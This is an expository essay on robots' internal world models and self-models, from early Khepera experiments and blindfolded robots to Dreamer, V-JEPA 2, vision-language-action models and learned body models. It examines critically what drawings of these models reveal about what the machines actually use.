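Owen Holland and Rod Goodman wanted to look inside a robot because they aimed to build a conscious machine. *Robots with internal models* (2003) sets out this aim and their belief that consciousness has something to do with sophisticated control systems. In *(Autonomous robots) + (Dynamic environment) + (Intelligent control) = Consciousness?*, they proposed to begin with a simple robot in a simple world, then make the world harder and give the robot more power to build models, while "spying" on those models. They guessed that the robot's model would at some point split into a model of the world and a model of itself, and that the self-model might turn out to be conscious.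 Holland later pursued the idea of a self-model with a humanoid robot called CRONOS.

The simple robot was a simulated Khepera that followed walls and avoided obstacles while the ARAVQ built its concepts. Holland and Goodman inverted these concepts to draw the robot's internal model, and then tested the model. According to Gamez, it could control the robot accurately, handle new or incomplete data, detect anomalies and inform decisions. He adds that Holland and Goodman did not claim the robot was conscious.

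Linåker's three concepts show how a table like this could do such jobs. Suppose sensor 6 fails, sensor 5 reads 0.20 and the others read zero. On the seven working sensors, the distance to "wall" is 0.01, to "right adjust" 0.17 and to "corner" about 0.76. The robot can take both the missing reading, 0.99, and the wheel speeds from "wall", and drive straight on. If a reading were far from all three concepts, the robot could raise an alarm. Closeness here is measured in the space of the ten numbers, so it means similar readings, not nearby places on a floor.

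Holland and Goodman's results are therefore good evidence that a robot can use its concepts. Aleksander's simulation did not provide evidence this strong that its explorer could use its predicted pictures. Holland and Goodman's results do not show that the robot used the map, because the map existed only on the experimenters' screen.

### Drawing a route the robot only predicted

In a 2005 paper in SSAISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness*, John Stening, Henrik Jacobsson and Tom Ziemke applied inversion to places where the robot was not driving at the time. Their simulated Khepera drove through two connected rooms, one larger than the other. The ARAVQ divided the route into three concepts: following a wall, turning left, and going straight through the corridor. A second network learned to predict the next concept and its duration from the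 current concept and its duration.

After ten changes of concept, the robot stopped. The network then took each of its predictions as its next input, for more than a lap. Every concept in the sequence was correct. The durations were about right for the left turns, too short for the corridor, and poor for the walls.

The wall durations are worth a closer look, because they are what gives each room its size. These are the four wall-following stretches in each room, in seconds, taken from the paper's figures for one lap:

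| | Real | Predicted while standing still |
|---|---|---|
| Large room | 6.7, 6.0, 6.1, 6.5 | 8.9, 6.3, 3.9, 1.2 |
| Small room | 3.4, 2.5, 2.6, 2.7 | 8.9, 6.3, 3.9, 1.2 |

The predicted rooms are identical. The real route has the same pattern of eight labels in each room, so a network that repeats a single room forever gets every label right. While the robot was driving and the network received real durations, its predictions differed slightly between the rooms. This difference disappeared once the network had only its own output as input. This fits another of the group's tests. When they lengthened the small room, the network still predicted more than 99% of the concepts correctly, and its predicted durations were about as good as before. But when they closed the corridor, which changes the order of the labels, nearly every prediction was wrong.

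Stening and colleagues inverted the predicted sequence to draw what they call the robot's "imagination". The lap starts and ends in the same corner of the large room, but the map shows these two points far apart. The map drawn from the real sequence doesn't close either, so most of this distortion doesn't come from the predictions. The three concepts don't include a right turn, so the program classifies most of each right turn as "wall", and the replay draws it with that concept's wheel speeds. With five concepts, including right turns, the map from the real sequence looks much more like the rooms. But the network predicted at most 18 of the 20 changes in a lap correctly, missing the two corridor concepts that occur only once each, and the group drew no imagined map for that version.

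In their view, one should compare the imagined map with the map of what the robot registered while driving, not with an observer's plan of the rooms. This is reasonable because the network received only concepts and durations. The two maps are fairly similar, but the same program drew both from the same three concepts, so they would share many bends and straight stretches even if the durations were badly wrong. The durations are a better test, and they show that the network did not preserve the difference between the rooms.

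The imagined route also had no effect on the robot. In the 2005 map-drawing experiment, a separate network did all the steering and would have taken the robot around the same rooms with the predictor switched off. Stening and colleagues call the parts that form concepts and make predictions "mere observers" of the robot's behaviour, and add that the predictions are not yet accurate enough to steer by. *Internal simulation of perception* (Ziemke, Jirenhed and Hesslow, 2005), by contrast, describes a robot that drove "blindfolded" using predicted sensor readings.

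## Do the scenes a robot predicts look like the world?

Dan-Anders Jirenhed ran the blindfolded robot experiments in 2001 with Tom Ziemke and the neuroscientist Germund Hesslow, inspired partly by a study of people. Lee and Thompson had let volunteers look around a room, then blindfolded them and asked them to walk to marks on the floor, avoid obstacles and throw things at targets. The volunteers did almost as well as with their eyes open. A robot that predicts its own sensor readings should be able to do something similar by using each prediction as its next input. The experiments showed nearly the opposite of what one would expect, which is that the most accurate predictor would be the best blind driver.

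### Right on average, wrong at the corners

The first robots were simulated Kheperas. *Exploring Internal Simulation of Perception in Mobile Robots* (Jirenhed, Hesslow and Ziemke, 2001) describes a network that took eight distance readings as input and produced two wheel speeds and a prediction of the next eight readings. It had three hidden units, whose activations went back into the network one step later as a short-term memory.

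Artificial evolution set the network's weights. A computer let 150 versions of the network drive around a maze, then picked the 60 best drivers and the 30 best predictors among them. It copied these 30 with random changes to make the next generation, and repeated the process for 500 generations. Jirenhed and colleagues then took 20 of the best predictors from each of two mazes and cut off their sensors for ten steps at a time, with 40 steps of normal driving in between.

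In the run that Ziemke and colleagues present as representative, ten steps were enough to cause errors. The robot twice failed to start a turn in time and once turned the wrong way. Another robot, which followed the wall on its right, predicted that one sensor on that side would always be fully active. This was correct most of the time, but the robot completely failed to predict the activity of three less active sensors that helped control its turns.

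Ziemke and colleagues blame the scoring. The sensors reach about 55 mm, roughly the width of the robot, so the front ones rarely respond, and the networks came to predict that the front readings would stay the same. Suppose a front sensor switches on once and off once in every 50 steps. Predicting no change is then right 48 times out of 50, and both errors occur at the corner, where the robot most needs the information. A score that counts all steps equally creates little selection pressure to correct them.

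### A false input that steers correctly

For the second series they changed nearly everything. A simulated "rod sensor" covered about 30 degrees ahead of the robot, with a range of about 30 cm, and delivered ten numbers that rose gradually as the robot approached a rod. The world was a loop of four equal corridors with a rod beyond the end of each. The walls were too low for the sensor, so the robot had to avoid them without being able to detect them.

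The new controller had two modules and no memory. The sensorimotor module turned the ten readings into two wheel speeds through five hidden units. The prediction module took the ten readings and the two wheel speeds and produced the next ten readings. Evolution worked on the sensorimotor module first, with the sensor on. At each step the robot scored

$$f = v_L + v_R - |v_L - v_R|$$

where a wheel speed of 1 is full speed forward, 0.5 is standing still and 0 is full speed backward. This is just twice the speed of the slower wheel, so driving straight ahead at full speed scores 2, standing still scores 1 and spinning on the spot scores 0.

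Next, the researchers evolved the prediction module using the same scoring formula, with the module's own predictions replacing the robot's sensor readings. A module scored well if the robot kept moving fast and straight through the corridors. The accuracy of the predictions no longer counted towards the score.

The best of these robots drove a full round blind, taking more than 100 steps and making four well-timed turns. Its path was so close to the sighted one that the two lines are hard to tell apart on the plot. Some runs lasted hundreds of steps. Yet the ten numbers that the robot fed itself were very different from real readings, and Ziemke and colleagues found no prediction module whose output looked like the real input.

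It isn't clear whether the change of score made the difference, because the sensor, the world and the network also changed. A sensor whose readings rise gradually is probably easier to work with than one that switches on just before a collision. Still, the result shows that a blind robot can drive well using inaccurate predictions.

### Why accurate readings would have failed

The robot's paths with the sensor on and on the blind round matched, but different hidden units produced the turns. With the sensor on, one unit, h2, controlled them. It was active while a rod was in view and drove the right wheel. When the rod slipped out of view at the end of a corridor, h2 became inactive, the right wheel slowed, and the robot turned right for five steps. On the blind round, h2 stayed fully active and did not contribute to the turns. Instead, h1 and h3 slowed the right wheel, and the turn took four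 steps.

The robot had to do something else when blind because it had no memory. Write $M$ for the sensorimotor module and $P$ for the prediction module. On the blind round, each list of readings $x_t$ determines the next:

$$x_{t+1} = P(x_t, M(x_t))$$

In this design, accurate predictions would have made the blind robot perform worse. For several steps of a real turn, no rod is in view and all ten readings stay at the same low level. If the predictions copied this perfectly, $x_{t+1}$ would equal $x_t$, and because the equation depends only on $x_t$, every later list of readings would also be the same. The robot would keep turning right forever. To leave the turn on time, it needs a different list at each step, as a counter does. Ziemke and colleagues found that four of the ten self-generated values did change continuously where the real ones jump or stand still.

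The counter need not have had a separate state for each corridor. Because the corridors were equally long, it could have counted through one corridor and one turn, then started again, and still taken the robot all the way round. Similarly, one repeated room was enough for the predictor of Stening and colleagues.

A viewer can therefore learn very little about what the robot could do from a plot of the ten numbers, but much more from a different display of the same loop. Many blind runs ended in a collision, and for one of these, Ziemke and colleagues removed the walls and rods and let the robot drive on across an empty floor. It got the time and angle of the first turn wrong, but then traced the shape of its usual round quite precisely. This path is also a display, with the wheels as the decoder, and it shows that the state carried the lengths of the straights and the sizes of the turns.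 A viewer could not see these by comparing the false readings with real ones.

Substitution is easy here because the readings are used only to set the wheel speeds. The robot turns ten numbers into two speeds, which means that many different inputs produce the same movement. The same is true of the toy robot with three hidden units. A substitute has to match the real input only in the ways that affect the rest of the machine.

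### Does this robot have an inner world?

Hesslow and Jirenhed (2007), in *The inner world of a simple robot*, argue that there is a prima facie case for saying that a simple robot has an inner world in the same sense as a human being. Their argument depends on a theory of thinking that Hesslow (2012) sets out in *The current status of the simulation theory of cognition*. Hesslow assumes that the brain can begin an action and suppress it before any muscle moves, and that it can activate its sensory areas from within, much as signals from the eyes or ears would. He also assumes that an action, whether completed or suppressed, can set off the sensory activity that would normally follow from it. Together these form a loop in which a suppressed action leads to a simulated perception, which leads to another suppressed action, and so on. Hesslow considers an inner world an unavoidable consequence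 of such a loop.

Hesslow does not think the loop needs pictures or maps. In an experiment by Tolman and Gleitman, a rat explored a maze with a dark box at the end of the left arm and a light box at the end of the right. It later received electric shocks in a different dark chamber, and when it was returned to the maze, it went straight to the right. Hesslow's explanation, which does not require the rat to consult a map, is that as it began to turn left, preparing the movement evoked the sight of the dark box, the sight evoked fear, and the fear stopped the turn. He answers the old question of what mental objects are made of by comparing them to television. People can see an actor on television without any actor inside the set, because the screen produces a pattern of light on the eye similar to the one the actor would produce. In his view, an inner image likewise needs only brain activity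 similar to that of seeing the object.

In the lecture *Internal Simulation as a Key to Cognitive Function* (2012), Hesslow raised two objections to the idea that the robot has an inner world. The first was that the loop may be merely a chain of causes, and the second was that if it counts as an inner world, so should any event inside any machine. He replied by imagining a better robot that responds differently to different inputs and can respond to the same input in many ways. For example, it could describe an obstacle in words or draw it, even when the input was simulated. Hesslow and Jirenhed hold that one could improve the robot along these lines without adding any new principle, and that it would then be intuitively reasonable to ascribe an inner world to it.

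The proposal to let the robot draw is good because it would turn the display into a test, which the existing robot would almost certainly fail.

If an engineer trained a drawing module on real readings and then connected it to the self-generated ones, nothing in its training would lead it to draw a rod, because the self-generated readings resemble nothing it was trained on. They evolved to suit only the wheels. To pass, the robot would need predictions that suit the wheels, the drawing module and the speech module all at once, and each new use rules out more of the possible stand-ins. Having many responses to the same input would therefore push a robot towards predictions that resemble real readings. The robot would also need some memory to deal with the dark stretch.

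Hesslow's theory also requires resemblance, since it defines simulated perception as activity similar to what an external stimulus causes. Ziemke and colleagues notice the difficulty and suggest that the robot's equivalent of a perception may lie in its hidden units, where the patterns of h1 and h3 on the blind round roughly match those on the sighted round. They add that some similarity is likely there anyway, because the hidden units have to produce similar wheel speeds on both rounds.

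### The museum guide's expected view

In Cicerobot, the predicted scene really was a picture. Cicerobot was a wheeled robot that gave guided tours at the Archaeological Museum of Agrigento in Italy, and its software included a 3D model of its surroundings with a model of the robot inside. Chella and Macaluso (2007), in *A Cognitive Robot Architecture Based on 3D Simulator of Robot and Environment*, describe how it kept the two in step:

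1. The controller sends a command to the motors and a copy of it to the simulator.
2. The simulator moves a whole cloud of virtual robots, each at a position where the real one might be, and draws the view from each position.
3. The program compares every drawn view with the real camera image and computes an error.
4. It keeps the positions with the best matches, drops the others, and repeats the process until the cloud shrinks to a single moving point.

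This method is called a particle filter. Here is a simplified example of the comparison. The camera image has long vertical edges at columns 40, 110 and 200. From one possible position the simulator draws them at 42, 111 and 198, an average error of 1.7 columns. From another it draws them at 65, 130 and 215, an average error of 20. The program keeps the first position. (The real program compares the spacing of the edges and allows for some distortion.)

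Cicerobot compares only long vertical edges. The simulator could show the walls in the wrong color without affecting the robot's estimate of its position, as long as the edges stayed in place. The expected view's many other similarities to the museum come from the people who built the 3D model. Cicerobot is the reverse of the blindfolded robot in this respect, because its prediction looks right to a visitor but the robot uses only a small part of what the visitor sees.

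It does use that part. Chella and Macaluso compared a tour guided by the full system with one that relied on odometry, which estimates position by adding up wheel movements. The two paths began together, drifted apart, came closer after a turn into a corridor, and then separated again. Chella and Macaluso conclude that the full system was more precise, but their graph shows the distance between the two paths, which isn't enough to tell which one was closer to the intended route.

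The program can also use the simulator to plan the robot's actions in advance. It simulates possible actions, picks one by some criterion, such as which result is closest to the goal, and repeats this from the simulated result until the plan is complete. This planning uses the 3D positions and does not need the flat image.

Chella and Macaluso nevertheless say that the flat image constitutes the robot's phenomenal experience, or what it sees at a given instant. *In Search of Computational Correlates of Artificial Qualia* (Chella and Gaglio, 2008) more cautiously places the image in an "iconic area" of the software and uses "artificial qualia" in a "somewhat metaphorical sense", without claiming that the robot truly experiences anything. If we equated what the robot sees with what its software responds to, a sparse drawing of vertical lines would show it better than the full rendered room.

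### What a training loss keeps

Later researchers let networks learn the model of the world from recorded images. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained one network to compress each frame of a video game into a short code (32 numbers for a racing game) and to rebuild the frame from that code. A second network learned to predict the next code from the current code and the player's action. A very small controller then chose actions using only the codes and the second network's hidden state, never the images. The first network's decoder could turn a series of predicted codes into a film, which people often call the agent's dream.

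In a second game, based on Doom, the player has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the dream, then tested it in the real game. A setting called temperature controlled how random the dream was. At a low temperature, the controller survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the dream but only 193 in the real game, slightly worse than random play. The monsters in that dream had largely stopped shooting. At a higher temperature, it survived for 918 steps in the dream and 1,092 in the real game. A viewer who judged the two dreams by how clear the corridor and the monsters looked would have missed the shortage of fireballs in the first.

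Which details get into the code depends on the loss, the number that training tries to make small. For a network that rebuilds images, a common choice is the squared error over all pixels:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ in the real image and $\hat{x}_i$ its brightness in the rebuilt one. Take an image of 64 by 64 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and a white ball of 4 pixels on a black floor. Leaving the ball out adds 4 to the loss. Now let a faint brick pattern cover 2,000 pixels of wall, and suppose that painting the wall a plain colour makes each of them wrong by 0.05. That adds 2,000 × 0.05², or 5. If the code has room for only one of them, training will favour the bricks, even in a game that is all about the ball. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this happen. Their network reproduced brick patterns on the walls in Doom and lost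 tiles on the road that mattered in the racing game. The neglected front sensors of the first Khepera experiments were a similar case, with rare moments in place of small objects.

Squared error also affects how an uncertain future looks. If the ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average of the two scenes, which shows a half-bright ball in each place. A viewer sees two faint balls, though the real scene will contain only one, at full brightness.

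The Dreamer programs, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, continued this line. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which learned to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft without any human examples. The program trains its controller on predicted codes and doesn't need to decode them into images to do so. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different parts of the training signal, they found that performance depended mostly on the part that comes from rebuilding the input. Having to rebuild images shaped the codes, although the controller never uses the rebuilt images.

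### Predictions without pixels

A network can also learn to predict codes without ever rebuilding an image. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, hides parts of a video and predicts the codes of the hidden parts. In outline its loss is

$$L_{\text{code}} = \sum_i |s_i - \hat{s}_i|$$

where $s_i$ is a number in the code that an encoder network computes from the full video and $\hat{s}_i$ is the prediction. Nothing here rewards the encoder for recording the position of every leaf on a tree. If nobody can predict how the leaves will move, leaving them out of the code makes the loss smaller.

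An encoder that gave the same code for every video would make prediction perfect but useless. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by computing the target codes with a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the loss does not adjust directly. The V-JEPA 2 loss favours whatever can be predicted from the rest of the video, whereas a pixel loss favours whatever covers many pixels. A model trained with either loss could represent a small, unpredictably moving object poorly.

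In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained the network on more than a million hours of internet video, then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version that predicts how the code changes when a robot arm moves. A person gives the arm a task by supplying a photograph of the desired result. The program encodes the photograph, tries many sequences of movements in the predictor, and picks the one whose predicted code is closest to the photograph's. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new image, and the search begins again. Choosing a movement took about 16 seconds, compared with about 4 minutes using a model that predicts video frames.

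The program does not produce an image of the future at any point in this process. To show people its predictions, Assran and colleagues trained a separate decoder that turns the model's codes into frames. Some of what these frames show may come from the decoder's training images. The arm would move the same way without the decoder. For this machine, the distance between two codes is a more faithful display of what drives the search, though it gives a viewer much less to look at.

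### Robots that draw before they move

Some recent robot models draw their plans before acting. They are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *CoT-VLA*, trained one to generate a picture of the scene as it should look a short time later, and then a short sequence of movements to get there. They report that it outperformed the best earlier model of this kind by 17% on real robot tasks and 6% in simulation. Generating the picture made the model about seven times slower on average.

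*MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses a sparser drawing. The model first roughly estimates depth, then draws a path of a few points across the camera image to show where the gripper will go, and then generates the movements. Its average success rate was 86.6% on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The path leaves out nearly everything in the scene, but a person can check at a glance whether it leads to the right object.

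If a user draws a different path on the camera image, the arm tends to follow it. This is better evidence that the model uses the path than a good success rate is. But the user's line enters the model as part of the image, while the model generates its own path, so a model could follow lines that people draw and still make little use of its own.

Better performance is even weaker evidence. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, studied robot models that write out intermediate steps, such as the positions of objects and of the gripper, before they act. They trained some models to produce these steps, then had them act without doing so. These models still did better than ones that had never learned to produce the steps, so part of the benefit seems to come from what the network learns during training. The same could be true of a model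 that draws, in which case its pictures would reflect what it learned in training more than a plan for what to do next.

The blindfold removed this doubt for Ziemke's robot, because only the readings it generated itself could reach the wheels. CoT-VLA's movements depend on the current camera image and the instruction as well as the predicted picture, so the arm might reach the cup with little help from the prediction. An experimenter could test this by replacing the predicted picture with one in which the gripper holds the bowl beside the cup, while keeping the camera image and the instruction the same. If the arm still goes for the cup, the predicted picture was not guiding it.

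## What does a robot's picture of its own body show?

A robot that reaches for a cup has to predict where its elbow will go. To do this, it needs a self-model, which is an internal model of its body and how the body moves. Engineers can write the self-model, or the robot can learn it from data. The two kinds can look much alike when drawn on a screen, but a drawing of a written self-model shows what the engineers knew about the body, while a drawing of a learned one can also reveal errors in what the robot learned.

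### A body the designers supplied

After his Khepera experiments, Owen Holland moved on to CRONOS, a humanoid robot closely based on human muscles and bones. His *A Strongly Embodied Approach to Machine Consciousness* (2007) starts from Kenneth Craik's idea that an animal or machine could behave intelligently if it carried in its head "a small-scale model of external reality and of its own possible actions". Holland proposed to represent the possible actions by letting a model of the robot interact with a model of the world. He thought the model of the robot might also be a useful analogue of a conscious entity.

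That model was to be SIMNOS, a physics simulation of CRONOS in its surroundings. Gamez, who worked on the project, describes a plan in which a program would use images from the robot's camera to work out the layout of the surroundings and the robot's movement through them. The program would keep SIMNOS and its virtual world up to date. SIMNOS would simulate possible actions, and CRONOS would then carry out the selected one.

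In early 2007, a few months before the project ended, CRONOS and SIMNOS were complete, but the team still had to set up the experiments. Holland's paper from the same year also refers to a time "when the system is completed". A picture of SIMNOS from that time therefore shows a working simulation, but not one that a robot was using to choose its actions. It also doesn't show anything CRONOS had learned about itself. If a tendon had snapped in the real robot, nothing in the plan Gamez describes would have made it snap in the simulated one.

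### A body inferred from tilting

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson reported a robot in 2006 that worked out its own structure. It had four legs, eight motorised joints, and sensors that measured how far its trunk tilted. Its program inferred the body from these tilts alone, in four steps:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records the tilt.
2. A search program generates candidate bodies, each a simulated figure made of jointed limbs. It discards those that would have tilted differently and varies the rest, until it has 15 that fit the recordings as well as possible.
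3. The program looks for the movement on which these 15 candidates disagree most.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the program returns to step 2 with one more recording.

In a simplified example of the third step, three candidates predict that the robot will tilt by 4, 5 and 5 degrees if it lifts a front leg, and by 2, 11 and 20 degrees if it straightens a back leg. Lifting the front leg would barely help the program choose between them. If the robot straightens the back leg and tilts by 10 degrees, that is evidence against the candidates that predicted 2 and 20.

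After 16 movements and about 260,000 simulations, the program had a best candidate, which the researchers could draw as a stick figure. The figure had the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 runs. When the robot chose its movements at random, 7 or 8 of 30 runs succeeded.

The robot cannot compare the figure with its real body. But the researchers found that runs whose candidates agreed with one another tended to have smaller errors (the correlation was 0.43), so they picked the run with the most agreement and used its best candidate from then on. The neat four-legged figure in their paper therefore comes from a run selected out of 30, and a run taken at random would more likely have produced the wrong body.

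Drawing only the winner also hides the disagreement among the candidates that guided the robot's movements. A display could draw all 15 on top of one another, so that a leg would look sharp if they agreed on it and blurred if they differed.

The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The program started again from the figure it had, but this time it could change only the sizes of the limbs. Its estimate of the damaged leg's length, now 9.7 cm, was off by 2.2 cm on average. With random movements, the average error was 4.6 or 5.6 cm, depending on the method. The program used the new figure to devise a different gait, and the robot moved forward again.

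This is strong evidence that the machine uses what the picture shows, because the program developed each gait entirely on the simulated body. But the picture could show the damage only because the program allowed limb sizes to change. If the leg had bent sideways, the program would have had to account for the new tilts by giving the simulated leg the wrong length.

A robot can cope with damage that its self-model does not include. Another program, for a six-legged robot, kept a model of the intact body after the robot was damaged, so a drawing of the model would have shown six sound legs throughout. The program learned to avoid movements that turned out differently on the real robot than in the model, and it found a good new gait in only 25 trials.

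### From points to a surface

Bongard's group avoided neural networks partly because people can check a simulated body by looking at it, which is hard to do with a network. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot that did use a network, and a way to draw what the network had learned. The robot was an arm with four joints. Given a point in space and a set of joint angles, the network computes whether the arm would occupy that point.

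More exactly, its output is a signed distance, which is the distance from the point to the nearest part of the arm's surface, with a minus sign if the point is inside the arm:

$$s = F(C(X), K(A))$$

Here $X$ is the point, $A$ is the list of joint angles, $C$ and $K$ are small networks that encode them, and $F$ is a third network that combines the two codes. The surface of the arm is wherever $s = 0$.

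To collect training data, the researchers let the arm move at random among five depth cameras, four around it and one above. They recorded 7,888 pairs, each made up of the arm's joint angles and a 3D scan, and made another 10,000 pairs in simulation. Training pushes the model's output towards zero at points on the scanned surface and away from zero elsewhere.

To draw the arm, a program fixes the joint angles and queries the network at every point of a grid. Even a coarse grid with 20 points in each direction takes 8,000 queries. Suppose the network returns 1.4, 0.4 and −0.6 cm at three neighbouring points 1 cm apart. The sign changes between the last two, so the surface passes between them, 0.4 cm beyond the second point. The program finds all such crossings and joins them into triangles that form a closed surface. The whole process took about 2.4 seconds.

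The network could also be drawn in other ways. According to Columbia Engineering, the researchers struggled with various visualization techniques before a self-image emerged. Lipson described it as a "gently flickering cloud" around the robot, but the surfaces in the paper look much more definite.

Boyuan Chen and colleagues report that the self-model is accurate to about one percent of the workspace. It also contains information that the surface doesn't show. When they froze $K$ and trained two small layers on top of it, much like a probe, the layers predicted the gripper's position to about 0.5 cm. An identical network trained from scratch was off by 1.3 cm.

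The robot's planner queries the network directly instead of using the picture, because the researchers found that loading the drawn surfaces into a standard robot simulator was too slow. In 100 simulated tasks, the arm had to touch a ball without hitting a block. The planner produced 95 paths it classified as collision-free, and 92 of them worked.

The planner's collision test also differs from the drawing rule. It adds up the network's outputs for points all over the block and reports a collision if the total is at or below a small threshold. As published, this rule could miss a collision that is visible in the picture. If one point is 1 cm inside the arm and 99 others are on average 10 cm outside it, the total is 989 cm, far above a small threshold. The actual program may well handle such cases, since most of the paths worked, but the published formula doesn't show how.

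Running the model backwards can help diagnose damage. When the researchers unplugged one motor, its joint stayed at 90 degrees. A program searched for the joint angles that best fit a new scan of the arm, and it kept finding about 90 degrees for that joint whatever the command. When they attached a plastic stick to the gripper, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the program diagnosed a change in the arm's shape. The researchers had provided for only these two diagnoses. The network then learned the new shape from 50 more scans in about eight minutes, and drawings from before and after show the stick added to the modelled body.

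### A body from silhouettes

In a study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2025, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with a single ordinary one. Software reduces each image to a silhouette of the arm, 100 by 100 pixels in size. The network outputs two numbers for each point in space, a density $\sigma$ (whether the arm is there) and a visibility $\alpha$ (whether the camera could see it). To predict a pixel, the program follows the line of sight from the camera through 64 points and adds up the products:

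$$p = \sum_{k=1}^{64} \sigma_k \alpha_k$$

Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and real pixels. At first the network tended to predict an entirely black image, leaving out the arm just as a network trained on pixel error can leave out a small ball. The researchers restarted such runs and began training on the central quarter of the image, where the arm takes up more of the picture.

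One camera is enough because the arm turns on its base, which gives the camera much the same views as moving around the arm would. The designers wrote this geometry into the program as formulas for the rotations of the first two joints, so the network had to learn only the arm's shape and the effects of the other two joints. According to the paper's abstract, however, the method eliminates the need for "kinematic priors", or built-in knowledge of how the joints move.

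The display shows the arm as a cloud of green points, drawn at whichever of the 640,000 queried points have a density above zero. The cloud looks three-dimensional, but Hu and colleagues could measure its accuracy only on flat images, which they acknowledge as a limitation. On 2,000 new poses, the predicted silhouettes matched the real ones more closely than the training images with the most similar joint angles did. This doesn't confirm the 3D shape, because a dent in the middle of a flat panel doesn't show in its outline from any angle.

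A viewer can also read too much into colours. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a self-model built from eight "neural bones". Training determines the bones' sizes and the order in which they connect. The researchers gave each bone its own colour, so the image looks like a labelled diagram of the robot's parts. The colours show how the model divides the body, but those divisions don't have to fall at the real joints.

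### Which body to model

All these robots learned alone. A robot that shares a room with people or other robots must first find out which visible body is its own. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, using a humanoid with 29 joints. A fixed camera films the scene, and standard software cuts out two silhouettes, one of the robot and one of a person or another robot. The program receives no labels identifying which is which.

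One network turns the robot's joint angles and heading into a code, and another turns each silhouette into a code. The program picks the silhouette whose code is most similar to the robot's. During training, it learns to match the robot's code to the pair of silhouettes from the same moment rather than to pairs from other moments. A bystander's posture has little to do with the robot's joints, so the program can improve only by giving more weight to the robot's silhouette.

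The program chose correctly in 99.69% of test images with a person and 99.50% of simulated images with a second, identical robot. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model that received the same scenes and joint angles, scored 43% and 62%. The result with identical robots is more convincing because the program could not have relied on appearance.

The researchers then trained a 3D self-model on the silhouettes the program had chosen. They scored it by the overlap between predicted and real silhouettes (the area they share divided by the total area they cover). It scored 0.902, the same as a model trained on perfectly labelled silhouettes. When they swapped the two bodies in 10% of the training images, the score fell to 0.867, and a "ghost occupancy" appeared around the other body. When they swapped them in half of the images, the score fell to 0.107.

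The self-model could guide real movements. In 44 of 50 trials, the robot's hand came within 10 cm of a small lamp, close enough to switch it on. In a harder task, the robot reached the lamp through a round hole in a board in 10 of 14 settings.

### Where the body ends

Yurun Chen and colleagues draw the body by showing only the points whose density is above a threshold. The choice of threshold can add or remove a body part in the picture. In the invented example below, a line of points runs from a robot's elbow, past its gripper and towards a bystander's sleeve.

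| Distance from elbow | 5 cm | 10 cm | 15 cm | 20 cm | 25 cm | 30 cm | 35 cm | 40 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Really there | forearm | forearm | wrist | gripper | finger | air | sleeve | air |
| Occupancy value | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Drawn if above 0.5 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | | |
| Drawn if above 0.3 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | | | |
| Drawn if above 0.2 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | | ■ | |
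| Drawn if above 0 | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | ■ | |

At a threshold of 0.5, the picture shows the robot without a finger. At 0.2, it shows the finger but also a piece of somebody's sleeve floating in front of the robot, and at 0 the sleeve appears as part of an arm 35 cm long. The network is the same in every row of the table. A threshold of 0.3 gives the right body, but we know this only because the table lists what is really there. If the finger had scored 0.22 and the sleeve 0.34, no threshold would have included the finger and left out the sleeve.

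With signed distances, however, drawing the surface at 1 cm instead of 0 makes the whole arm 1 cm thicker on every side. Drawing it at −1 cm removes every part less than 2 cm thick, probably starting with the fingers.

The threshold can affect what the robot does as well as what people see. Hu and colleagues compute the position of the hand by averaging all the points with a density above zero, so a faint point counts as much as a dense one. If one in a hundred of these is a stray point 50 cm away, the computed position shifts by half a centimetre. Yurun Chen and colleagues instead weight each point by its density, so a faint stray point has less influence.

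### Mass, force and doubt

If a robot's hollow plastic arm were filled with lead, a drawing of the arm would stay the same as long as the joint angles did. The learned 3D self-models would also stay the same, because they contain only geometry. The US National Science Foundation describes Boyuan Chen's network as one that "understands physical movement and mass", but the network takes a point and some joint angles as input and outputs a distance, and its training data contain no weights or forces. SIMNOS was a physics simulation, so it did calculate with masses and forces, but a picture of it would not show them. A viewer therefore can't tell from the pictures which of these models leave out mass.

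The omission matters a great deal for some tasks. Yurun Chen's humanoid copied a person's whole-body poses with an average error of 3.6 cm, but it needed external support to stay upright. Its self-model covers neither gravity nor contact with the floor, so it could not be used to keep the robot balanced. Hu and colleagues point out that a flexible robot changes shape under load, and they plan to add measurements of joint torque or motor current. Bongard's group used a self-model that does simulate physics, but their robot's real gait still differed from the simulated one, and they thought friction was one likely reason.

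The drawn surface also looks equally certain everywhere. An occupancy value of 0.34 might come from a thin finger that training has blurred, or from a pose unlike any in the training data. The network outputs only that number, and the threshold then reduces it to "body" or "not body".

### A body model and a sense of self

Some of the researchers relate their work to the much larger subject of self-awareness. "We humans clearly have a notion of self," Boyuan Chen told NSF, describing this notion as a self-model that tells us what volume of space we occupy. Lipson told Columbia Engineering that an earlier arm's ability to imagine itself was crude compared to ours but "on the path to machine self-awareness". Hu and colleagues also write of a step towards self-awareness and compare their robot to a person looking in a mirror, but they caution that robots remain limited compared with the complex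 cognition of living beings.

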